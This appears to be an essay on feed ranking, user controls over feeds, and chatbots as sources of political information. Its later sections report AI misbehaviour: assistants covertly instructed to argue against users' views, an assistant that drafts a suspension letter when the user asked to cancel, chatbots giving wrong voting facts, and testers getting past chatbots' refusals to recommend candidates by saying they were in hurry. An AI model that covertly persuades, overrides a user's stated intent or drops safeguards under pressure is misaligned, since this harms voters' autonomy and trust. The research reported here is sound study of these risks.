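Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds that its users can subscribe to. William Brady and colleagues used this to run an experiment with 2,000 American users over the eight weeks around the November 2024 election. They randomly assigned people to one of three feeds, which Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another by date. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, and more to constructive posts.

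Compared with a feed in date order, the engagement feed increased moral outrage by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) adds that the engagement feed showed people 57.3% more political posts after the election. Its users came to think people in their network disliked the other party more than they did, but they did not post, like or share differently.

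The engagement feed also made people worse at judging whether others found toxic posts acceptable, but sources conflict on the direction of the error. In Northwestern's press release, Brady says users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that users thought others were less tolerant of toxicity than they really were, perhaps because toxic posts so often start fights. A summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, matches Kellogg Insight's account.

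The redesigned feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed did, and it helped them judge more accurately what others found acceptable. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. But according to the same summary, it did not significantly reduce partisan animosity, and there was no detectable change in how extreme people's positions on issues were. Bluesky's users lean left, so results might differ on a more divided network.

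### From a changed attitude to lost autonomy

Neither Gauthier and colleagues' result for X nor the null results from Meta and YouTube establish whether those platforms undermined their users' autonomy.

Suppose Marta switches to the ranked feed and decides after seven weeks that crime should be a higher priority. She may have seen that burglaries in her town had doubled, checked the figure and changed her mind. Or she may have scrolled past forty alarming posts that gave her no reason to think crime was rising, and come away feeling that it was everywhere. She would give the same survey answer in both cases, but only in the first did the feed help her to think, as a deliberative democrat would want.

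The political direction of the change also does not determine whether it is manipulation. Someone who calls a shift to the right manipulation should ask whether they would say the same about a shift to the left produced the same way.

A null result is just as ambiguous. If a feed hid every good argument against Marta's views, she might keep them, and an experiment that looked for changed attitudes would find nothing. The woman whose news app showed her football had no say over her feed, whether or not her politics changed. Averages can also hide opposite effects, since a ranking that pushed half its users to the left and half to the right might appear to do nothing.

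Dworkin's test is whether a person would stand by an attitude if she knew how she had come by it. It fits these cases better, but it is hard to apply to the accounts participants followed. Participants chose whom to follow, and those who kept following an account may well have approved of what they read. But X's ranking had affected which accounts they came across, by showing them more activists and fewer news organisations. Many people would want to know that before deciding whether their new opinions were really their own, though others might learn it and not mind.

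After an experiment ends, researchers could show participants how the ranking had changed their feeds, then ask whether they stand by their new opinions and can give reasons for them. If most do, the attitude change is weak evidence of lost autonomy. If many are dismayed, it is much stronger evidence. Their answers would be directly relevant but not conclusive, since people may defend an opinion simply because they now hold it.

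Accuracy is also a better guide than attitude change to how a feed affects autonomy. A voter who overestimates how much her neighbours hate the other party is reasoning from a false premise, which harms her however she votes. Brady and colleagues' experiment therefore bears more directly on autonomy than the larger attitude shifts on X do. In that experiment, an engagement ranking made people judge those around them less accurately, though it did not change their own behaviour. The drop in accuracy was modest, about five points on the survey's scale for judging what others find acceptable.

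### Who may choose a "prosocial" aim

Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the browser extension had affected their experience on X. Most (74.2%) had noticed no effect, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Keeping participants unaware is good scientific practice, because people who know what an experiment is for may give the answers they think the researchers want. The experiment also shows that whoever controls a feed can change how people feel about their fellow citizens without those people noticing.

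The participants had agreed to take part, were paid and could leave at any time. A platform that introduced the same ranking for everybody would have no such agreement, beyond terms of service that few people read. It could also use the software to make people colder towards their opponents instead of warmer, as the researchers did by changing the instructions.

A company could reply that ranking by engagement needs a justification too, and Piccardi and colleagues note that platforms already intervene in people's feeds and control what they see. But this defends the change only by comparison with a practice that is itself hard to defend, and it does not show that a company may pursue any aim it considers good.

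Warmth between parties is also a debatable aim. If a party's leaders call for violence, disliking that party may be reasonable, and a feed that softened the dislike would leave people less well informed. Opposition to working with the other party, one of the eight features in the experiment on X, is a position that many honest campaigners have held. The extension moved a post only if it had at least four features, which protects most ordinary disagreement. The rule still affected the two sides unequally, classing about 34% of political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats'. That difference may accurately reflect what the two groups were seeing, but Republicans could fairly ask who had checked that it did.

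Designers can make such choices without seeing them as choices. Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself", only evening out whose voices people heard. Yet Northwestern describes the same feed as making toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, so someone had to decide what counts as toxic or constructive. Stray and colleagues are more open about this. They say algorithms designed to shift attitudes raise serious ethical and political questions, and that they want to make conflict constructive without eliminating it or enforcing consensus.

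The main reason for a prosocial ranking is its effect on other people and on public life, so it is not quite right to call it paternalistic. Users in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had slightly worse experiences, so a company could hardly claim to be acting purely for their benefit. It would be asking them to accept that for the sake of a shared political good. Democracies often ask the same of citizens, but they are supposed to do so openly, through a process that people can challenge. Published targets, Stray's mini-publics and an option for users to decline would each meet part of that standard.

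Letting users choose the ranking would avoid most of these objections. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, which will offer customised prosocial feeds to users of Bluesky and related apps. But a feed that makes people less hostile is likely to attract those who already worry about hostility, and the angriest users may never try it. A default would reach them, provided the company told them about it and made it easy to leave. Both browser-extension experiments kept participants unaware of how their feeds had changed, so they cannot show how much of the warming would last if people knew that somebody was trying to produce it.

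## What controls over the feed give users

If users choose their own ranking, a company doesn't have to decide what is good for them. How much they can choose depends on the control. Some controls let users reject a single video, while others let them have third-party software rank the whole feed.

### Feedback on one item

Suppose Marta is tired of shouting politicians and presses "Not interested" on a clip of them. The system adds this to its data about her and lowers its predictions of her interest in similar clips. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants said they had used such a button, while only three had subscribed to topics. Some participants found that platforms responded slowly or hardly at all.

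Mozilla's 2022 study *Does This Button Work?* tested how well YouTube's controls prevent unwanted recommendations. More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting videos. The button sent YouTube a different signal depending on the volunteer's group, and sent nothing in the control group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, but "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

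In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), bots that pressed "Not interested" removed 88% of the videos on an unwanted topic from their home pages, a much better result than Mozilla's volunteers got. The bots pressed the button repeatedly on one topic and did little else, while the volunteers rejected an occasional video during ordinary viewing, which probably explains much of the gap. The button therefore seems to work for someone persistent. In a survey for the same study, 44% of American YouTube users did not know it existed.

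A newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested TikTok's mobile app in fifteen experiments with automated accounts, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each experiment, an account watched every video on its topic that appeared in its feed. The researchers then copied the account, including its viewing history. Some copies skipped videos on the topic, and others watched them and then marked them "Not interested". Both methods reduced how often the topic appeared over the next 200 videos. Marking videos "Not interested" usually worked better than skipping them, even though the accounts that did so had also watched the videos.

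But TikTok users can reach the button only through the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video, and its effect often did not last. When some of the copies went back to watching the topic, many of their feeds filled with it again, more often with cooking and fitness than with betting.

People do change their minds, so a feed should respond to some extent when someone starts watching a topic again. But a man who is trying to give up betting may watch one betting video in a weak moment without wanting to withdraw his earlier "Not interested". The system treats "Not interested" as a signal that his later behaviour can outweigh, whereas an instruction would hold until he cancelled it.

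### Topics and sliders

A keyword filter is closer to an instruction, because the user lists words and the app blocks videos that contain them. But it matches words rather than topics. If Marta blocks a party leader's name, she loses reports on his tax plans along with his shouting matches. She will still see a shouting match that doesn't name him.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a mock-up of a TikTok-like app with finer controls. Sliders set how much the feed relied on each kind of data, such as search history or friends' activity, and whether recent behaviour counted for more than older behaviour. Users could also mix in random videos, ask for material that challenged their views, and save combinations of settings as "modes" for work or relaxation. When asked which single feature they would keep, seven participants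 chose the random videos and another seven the modes.

Participants liked having these controls, but the mock-up had no real recommender behind it, so the study cannot show that the sliders would work. The study is more informative about existing settings. Twelve of the 19 participants felt they had little control over the systems they used, and few had explored the settings. Some did not expect the settings to help, some could not find them, and one did not know they existed. Most participants were students or worked in technology, research or design, so the general public may well explore settings even less.

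### A feed without profiling

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include at least the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking appears.

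Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. That version does not have to be the default, work well, or be chronological. According to Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations*, TikTok users who turn personalisation off see videos popular in their area and worldwide, while their "Following" and "Friends" feeds are in date order.

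A feed of popular videos is based on other people's behaviour rather than the user's own, so the woman who wanted news of her town council probably wouldn't find any there. Turning off profiling protects people from one use of their data, but it doesn't let them tell the system what they want.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Until January 2026, Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps switched them back to a profiled feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app.

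Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, and other European groups complained about this to the Irish regulator in April 2025 (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent provisional ruling before the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October. The court ruled on 2 October that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* lists what the court found on each screen.

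| Screen | Could users easily switch to a version without profiling? |
|---|---|
| Instagram home and comments, iPhone app and website | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android app | No, the switch was hidden |
| Instagram Reels (short videos) | No, the switch was hidden |
| Facebook home | No, users had to go through a separate menu |
| Facebook comments | Yes |
| Facebook Reels | No, there was no such version |

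The court also held that switching people back was a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that misleads users or wears them down. Having to choose again at every visit led to "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court accepted that freedom to choose a recommender is fundamental to the freedom to gather information, which is essential to a democratic process such as an election.

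The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last and to put the switch where people could easily find it, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. It refused to order Meta to label profiled feeds as such.

On 28 October, the day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so Dutch voters went to the polls without the changes. Meta says it made them on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users would wait until mid-March while it fixed technical problems. According to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026), Dutch users can now permanently choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow.

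By the appeal hearing, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law and mainly disputed whether the case was urgent. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. The court rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that the small arrow beside Instagram's "For You" label was too obscure, reasoning that people know such arrows open menus.

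Bits of Freedom also complained that choosing the feed without profiling removed useful functions from the app, but neither court ruled on this because the organisation had not attached a claim to it. The complaint matters for agency because a company can respect a user's choice of feed and still make the app unpleasant to use for those who choose it.

The orders are provisional and apply only in the Netherlands. Meta says it will contest the breach in full proceedings and has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. According to Fabbri, the European Commission had not officially interpreted "directly and easily accessible" as of July. EDRi (2026) has filed a complaint alleging that YouTube's option without profiling is also counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

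The platforms' own auditors are a weak check on feed controls. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes Meta's auditor, EY, as finding Facebook's feed options "directly and easily accessible". The Dutch court found that Facebook's home page did not meet that standard. The paper criticises such audits for overlooking whether users understand the controls and notice any difference when they use them.

### Instructions in plain language

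With a large language model, a user can describe the feed she wants, and the software checks each post against her description. She isn't limited to a company's list of topics, but she has to know what she wants and put it into words.

People find it hard to describe the feed they want, a problem that *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the "articulation gap". They ask for "funny posts" or "important news" without foreseeing the decisions this leaves open, such as how much sarcasm to allow. The researchers asked 400 people to describe a feed for Bluesky. They then randomly assigned some to an interview with a chatbot, which asked what the feed was for and brought up kinds of posts it would have to handle. The others got similar written guidance and revised their descriptions alone.

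After the interview, 48% of people preferred the new feed to the one from their original description, 29% preferred the original and 23% were neutral. Among those who revised alone with written guidance, preferences split almost evenly, so the interview helped in a way that the guidance did not. However, a chatbot that suggests options during an interview can also influence what people say they want, so the resulting feed may partly reflect its suggestions.

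Smaller trials suggest what everyday use would require. In *Bonsai* (2025), 15 Bluesky users built feeds from written instructions. They found new content and filtered out posts they disliked, but this took more effort than they were used to. In *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people compared three sets of controls. They used broad instructions to set a direction, buttons on posts to refine it and filters to remove content. They cared most about being able to check what an instruction had done and fix mistakes.

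Choosing values from a list takes less writing than describing preferences in words. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Users can set how much wisdom they want, but the results depend on which posts a language model classifies as wise.

### A ranking from someone else

Users can also hand the ranking to a third party. Middleware is software from an outside provider that selects or orders a platform's posts for its users. Bluesky's custom feeds are the main working example. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, explains how they work:

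1. The user finds a feed through people she knows or Bluesky's search tool, and pins it to her navigation bar.
2. When she opens it, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's provider.
3. The provider's software returns a ranked list of posts.
4. Bluesky shows her those posts.

According to Popowski and colleagues, tens of thousands of custom feeds exist, and some have tens of thousands of users. A user who dislikes one feed can switch to another without losing their account or the people they follow. On a platform that ranks everything itself, they may have to leave to get a different ranking.

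Middleware is the most extensive control because it takes the choice of ranking objective away from the platform. But someone has to pay for the provider's servers, and the provider learns when an identifiable person opens its feed. A feed called "Balanced Politics" could be biased, and few subscribers would read its code to find out. Middleware also depends on the platform's cooperation. Article 38 does not require a platform to admit outside rankings, since the platform can itself supply the option that doesn't use profiling. Without the platform's help, outsiders need workarounds like the browser extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

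### How many people leave the default

The few available figures on how many people use optional controls differ widely. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 24% of the X users had been using the date-order feed instead of the ranked default. *Measuring Risk* (2026), from the Georgetown University research institute KGI, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature that prompts them to take a break.

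These numbers are not directly comparable, because the X sample consisted of active adult users and X's two feeds are tabs at the top of the screen, whereas Meta's figure concerns teenagers and a different kind of tool. They do suggest that most people keep the default, though considerably more may switch when the alternative is visible and easy to understand.

Surveys suggest much stronger demand. A 2024 release from the campaign People vs Big Tech reported that 61% of EU citizens want social media recommender systems based on behavioural profiling turned off, compared with Meta's figure of 1%, though the campaign wanted that result.

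Low use of feed settings is poor evidence that people don't want control, because use also depends on how well the settings work. A setting that resets itself will have few regular users. Companies may also limit how effective a tool can be. According to KGI, TikTok's leaders initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%.

The best evidence could now come from the Netherlands, where Meta can count how many people choose the lasting option and how many switch back. The Commission evidently lacks such figures. Fabbri describes how, in August 2025, it invited bids for research on matters including how often users switch to a feed without profiling or change other settings.

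A control can be worth having even if few people use it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal noted that the 4% still waiting for Meta's changes were a small percentage but a significant number of people. The same would be true if only 4% ever chose the feed.

### When everyone gets the feed they chose

Even controls that work perfectly would not spread the news of the school closure. Tom could write "football and house prices, no politics" and get exactly that, and Marta could subscribe to a feed that shows only her own party. A precise control might remove more of the other side's posts than Milli and colleagues' ranking by stated preference did.

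Forcing political posts into Tom's feed would take away the control he had just gained. Helberger's divided page is a better remedy if everyone gets the common section and controls the rest of their own page.

Controls also favour people with the time and confidence to use them. Someone who works two jobs has the same vote as a computer science student but is less likely to test feed descriptions.

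### Defaults, curators and agents

Better defaults would help people who never open the settings, but it isn't obvious which default is better. A feed in date order doesn't rank posts by predicted engagement, yet Guess and colleagues found that it increased political and untrustworthy content on Facebook and Instagram. A company could instead set no default and ask new users once, in neutral terms, which feed they want. It would then have to keep that answer, as the Dutch court required, and occasionally remind people that they can change it. Many would choose without much thought, but they would at least know they had a choice.

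Delegating to a trusted curator also requires only one decision. Marta could let her local newspaper, a library or a trade union rank her political news, much as people have long let editors choose their front pages. If thousands of her neighbours picked the same curator, they would have some stories in common again. But she would depend on that curator's judgement and honesty. The owner of a popular feed could sell it to someone who slants it before an election, and subscribers might not notice. Published criteria, notice of important changes and an easy way to leave would reduce this risk. Being able to leave easily matters most, because it lets subscribers act on their doubts without proving them.

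Software agents could make these choices continuously. In *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, Sun (2026) defines these agents as personal assistants that run on the user's side, act only for the user, and compare what several platforms offer. He discusses mainly shopping because he thinks people cannot meaningfully delegate the experience of reading or watching something, though an agent may filter and schedule what they read or watch.

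Even filtering delegates a great deal in politics, because an agent that reads a thousand posts and passes on ten determines what Marta will not see. The risks Sun lists apply here too. An agent told to buy a reliable laptop might choose the cheapest one with decent reviews and ignore preferences the user never stated. If Marta asks for election news without the shouting, her agent might drop an angry speech by flood victims whose complaint she would have wanted to hear. Sellers may write product data to manipulate shopping agents, and campaigns would have the same incentive to write posts that manipulate news agents. An agent that works across platforms also builds a fuller record of its user than any single platform has.

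An agent could still serve her better than a feed ranked by watch time, since it can follow an instruction and ask when the instruction is unclear. But she would then depend on the agent's maker instead of the platform, and that company may have commercial interests too. To keep some control, she would need to be able to look through what the agent left out, correct it, and take her instructions to a competitor.

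## Chatbots and AI summaries as sources of political information

An agent that filters Marta's news shows her posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot writes the text itself. If she asks one whether the council should close the school, it writes one short answer, choosing the facts, their order and the wording, and perhaps drawing a conclusion. A page of search results would at least have shown her that the council and a parents' group disagreed.

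A slanted selection is therefore harder to spot in a chatbot's answer than in a feed. Vrijenhoek and colleagues can compare the articles a feed shows with those it could have shown, but an answer has no separate items to count, and nothing on the screen shows that an argument is missing. However, Marta can ask a chatbot for the best case against closure or a simpler explanation of the school budget, which she can't do with an ordinary feed.

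Survey estimates of how many voters use AI for political information vary widely. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites another survey in which two in five had used AI to look up election information. The second survey may have counted people who only read an AI summary above their search results. Most political questions people ask chatbots are factual, such as when the election is. According to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (Free Systems), Claude users get information from it rather than recommendations.

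### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the attitude experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved these ratings, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them.

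| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI stayed about four points ahead.

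The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When held to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, which also found that factual detail matters a great deal to persuasion, while the evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed.

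Five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Those participants had agreed to take part in a persuasive conversation. A company that wanted to sway its users would first have to get them talking about the subject. In May 2025, people noticed when the chatbot Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

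Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler form of persuasion. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and paid American voters to use it for a month. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to use one of two versions for eight weeks: an unmodified assistant, or one instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. At the end, some of the voters with the unmodified assistant had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

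The covert version moved support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert effect was barely detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added an economics story and topic suggestions to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the topic. The mentions were also short, and users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic did not change their minds more. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it.

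The gap between 1 and 21 should be interpreted with caution, partly because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. If it faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues observed, about three of the 21 points would remain after several months. A company can also change a chatbot's instructions for all its users at once, whereas few people choose to debate basic income with a chatbot. By the index, open conversations with one user in eleven would shift average opinion about as much as covert argument aimed at all users.

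### Is hidden influence the main danger?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, and much of the worry about chatbots is that companies might secretly instruct them to favour one side. These experiments suggest that the most persuasive influences can be quite open. After the open conversation, participants were far more likely than others to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet it had changed many of their minds.

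Persuasion by a chatbot, like the changes of opinion on X, is not in itself a loss of autonomy. It is more worrying that false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. A system built to win arguments with as many claims as possible, true or not, would be manipulative by Klenk's definition even if it disclosed its purpose at the start.

Hidden influence still matters, and another test by Velez and colleagues suggests that the risk is greatest when people want political information from a chatbot. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Its background instructions were to present social media favourably to some participants and to give others a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. In the main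 experiment the chatbot had to wait for an opening, but a voter who asks about a candidate raises the subject herself.

An outsider can look for such a slant by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change. This is easier than auditing a personalised feed, although an assistant that stores information about its users may give each of them different answers.

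### Voting rules and candidate lists

Someone who asks a chatbot when registration closes mainly needs the right date. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a study of seven AI services by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit Gardner founded. In a sample from October 2026, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, skip a required step or go to vote on the wrong day.

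Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. The nonprofit said its own comparison found that Claude's website gave similar answers.

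Other tests had better or worse results depending on the questions. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, in which accuracy was 92% to 95% for most answers about how, when and where to vote, but lower in Spanish. A broader study by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections (Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026)). All these tests grade only the answers, so they can't show how many people missed a vote because of an inaccurate one.

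Omissions may harm autonomy more than wrong dates do. In a test described in the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for 88.9% of queries about governors' races. A voter can check a date against an official website, but she has no reason to look up a candidate she has never heard of. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its responses.

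Chatbots get election facts wrong partly because their training data stops at a certain date, so they have to search the web for anything newer, which exposes them to bad sources. In October 2026 the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to making up survey data, and Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found the firm's polls in AI answers about 15 races. Human editors missed the problem too, since The New York Times and other poll aggregators had used the same numbers. But aggregators list their polls by name, while a chatbot may say that a candidate leads by three points without making clear where the number came from.

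### Summaries above the search results

People choose to ask a chatbot, but an AI summary appears above search results whether or not they wanted one. In 2025 the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. When a Google results page had a summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one.

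Pew did not assign the summaries at random, and Google may show them more often for questions that a short answer can settle. Clicking through to a source is also not always worthwhile. But if few people open the sources, links below a summary do little to correct a biased selection.

Quality also varies by product. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some search summaries seemed to warrant more caution.

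### Advice and dependence

The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that NPR had also tested whether five chatbots would tell people how to vote. All five refused at first. According to Bot Mutiny, the testers got around most refusals by saying they were in a hurry. After two or three prompts, all but Gemini listed candidates for an invented liberal voter and an invented conservative one. OpenAI objected that a test designed to draw out a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

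A chatbot that refuses to recommend candidates keeps its company's political leanings from influencing votes, but it also denies people help in applying their own values. Listing candidates who match a voter's stated criteria is close to what voting-advice websites have long offered. Those sites, however, typically show each party's position on every question, so users can check the match. Recommending a candidate because the user is in a hurry is an especially poor policy, since hurried users are the least likely to check.

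A user can also keep her aims but let a chatbot judge how to achieve them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced, so the tactical vote was unnecessary, though nobody could have known that when she asked.

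Most evidence about dependence on chatbots comes from outside politics. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. In some of these cases, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. The researchers could see only transcripts, so they measured potential rather than actual harm. Users gave the riskier conversations higher ratings, which suggests that training an assistant on user ratings could encourage harmful responses, much as ranking by engagement can promote harmful content.

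*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment with 360 people that shows how an assistant can change a decision while appearing to carry it out. In one condition, the instruction was to cancel something, but the assistant drafted a letter that only suspended it. Three quarters of participants sent the letter. Only 11 of them still said they wanted to cancel, so many of the others may have come to accept suspension. Sending the letter would look like consent whether or not a participant had changed their mind.

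*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, tests AI assistants on six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. The assistants' support for user agency was low to moderate overall, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but were worst at avoiding attempts to manipulate users' values. This weakness matters a great deal in politics, and an overall score would hide it. The models tested have since been replaced by newer ones.

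### Machines that draft a consensus

AI can also help citizens deliberate with each other. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the best combined ranking.
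4. Members criticise that statement in writing, and the language model revises it.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues report that participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's revised statements took account of dissenters' criticisms. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

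Later projects used such methods outside the laboratory. Andrew Konya and colleagues (2025) describe a process that combined language models with bridging-based ranking for about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It produced joint statements that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. The participants already worked for peace and the study had no comparison group, so the result is limited evidence of how the method would work for committed opponents. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, nearly 8,000 residents took part in an online consultation in 2025, and an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised their ideas.

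When the Habermas Machine appeared, Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, told the *Guardian* that participants don't get to explain their feelings to each other, and so may not develop empathy for people who disagree. She also worried about minorities too small to influence the statement but who would be hit hardest by the decision.

Both objections apply to the school. The mother without a car could write a paragraph about crossing town every morning, and the model could reduce it to half a sentence about transport. Tom could approve the final statement without learning that she exists. The group can reject a draft, but it sees only the compromises that the model generates. Publishing the original opinions beside the statement would help. So would using the draft to open a public meeting rather than replace one, because the model would save people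 the work of drafting and they would still argue with each other.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is meant to let people know when AI is involved. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with some exceptions (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*). Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and must mark synthetic content in a form that software can read. Organisations that use AI to produce deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, must disclose that use.

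The last duty does not cover text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written election summary without a label if an editor checks it. This exemption is reasonable because readers have someone to hold to account, but its value depends on how carefully the editor reads the summary.

Disclosure helps most where people might otherwise be mistaken. Political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and a voter who thinks she is texting a local volunteer is wrong about who is persuading her and how much effort that takes. On Dworkin's account, she needs these facts to judge how she formed her new opinion.

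Labelling does less to limit persuasion itself. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. This isn't necessarily a failure, since a good argument is just as good when it comes from a machine. But people are bad at picking out false claims, and a label does not help them do it.

Marks on content are also easy to lose. Anthropic now puts an invisible watermark in text from its newer models, but warns that a missing watermark does not prove a person wrote the text. Kovalchuk adds that taking a screenshot or changing the file format can be enough to remove the evidence of where content came from. A propagandist who runs a modified model on private computers does not have to add a mark.

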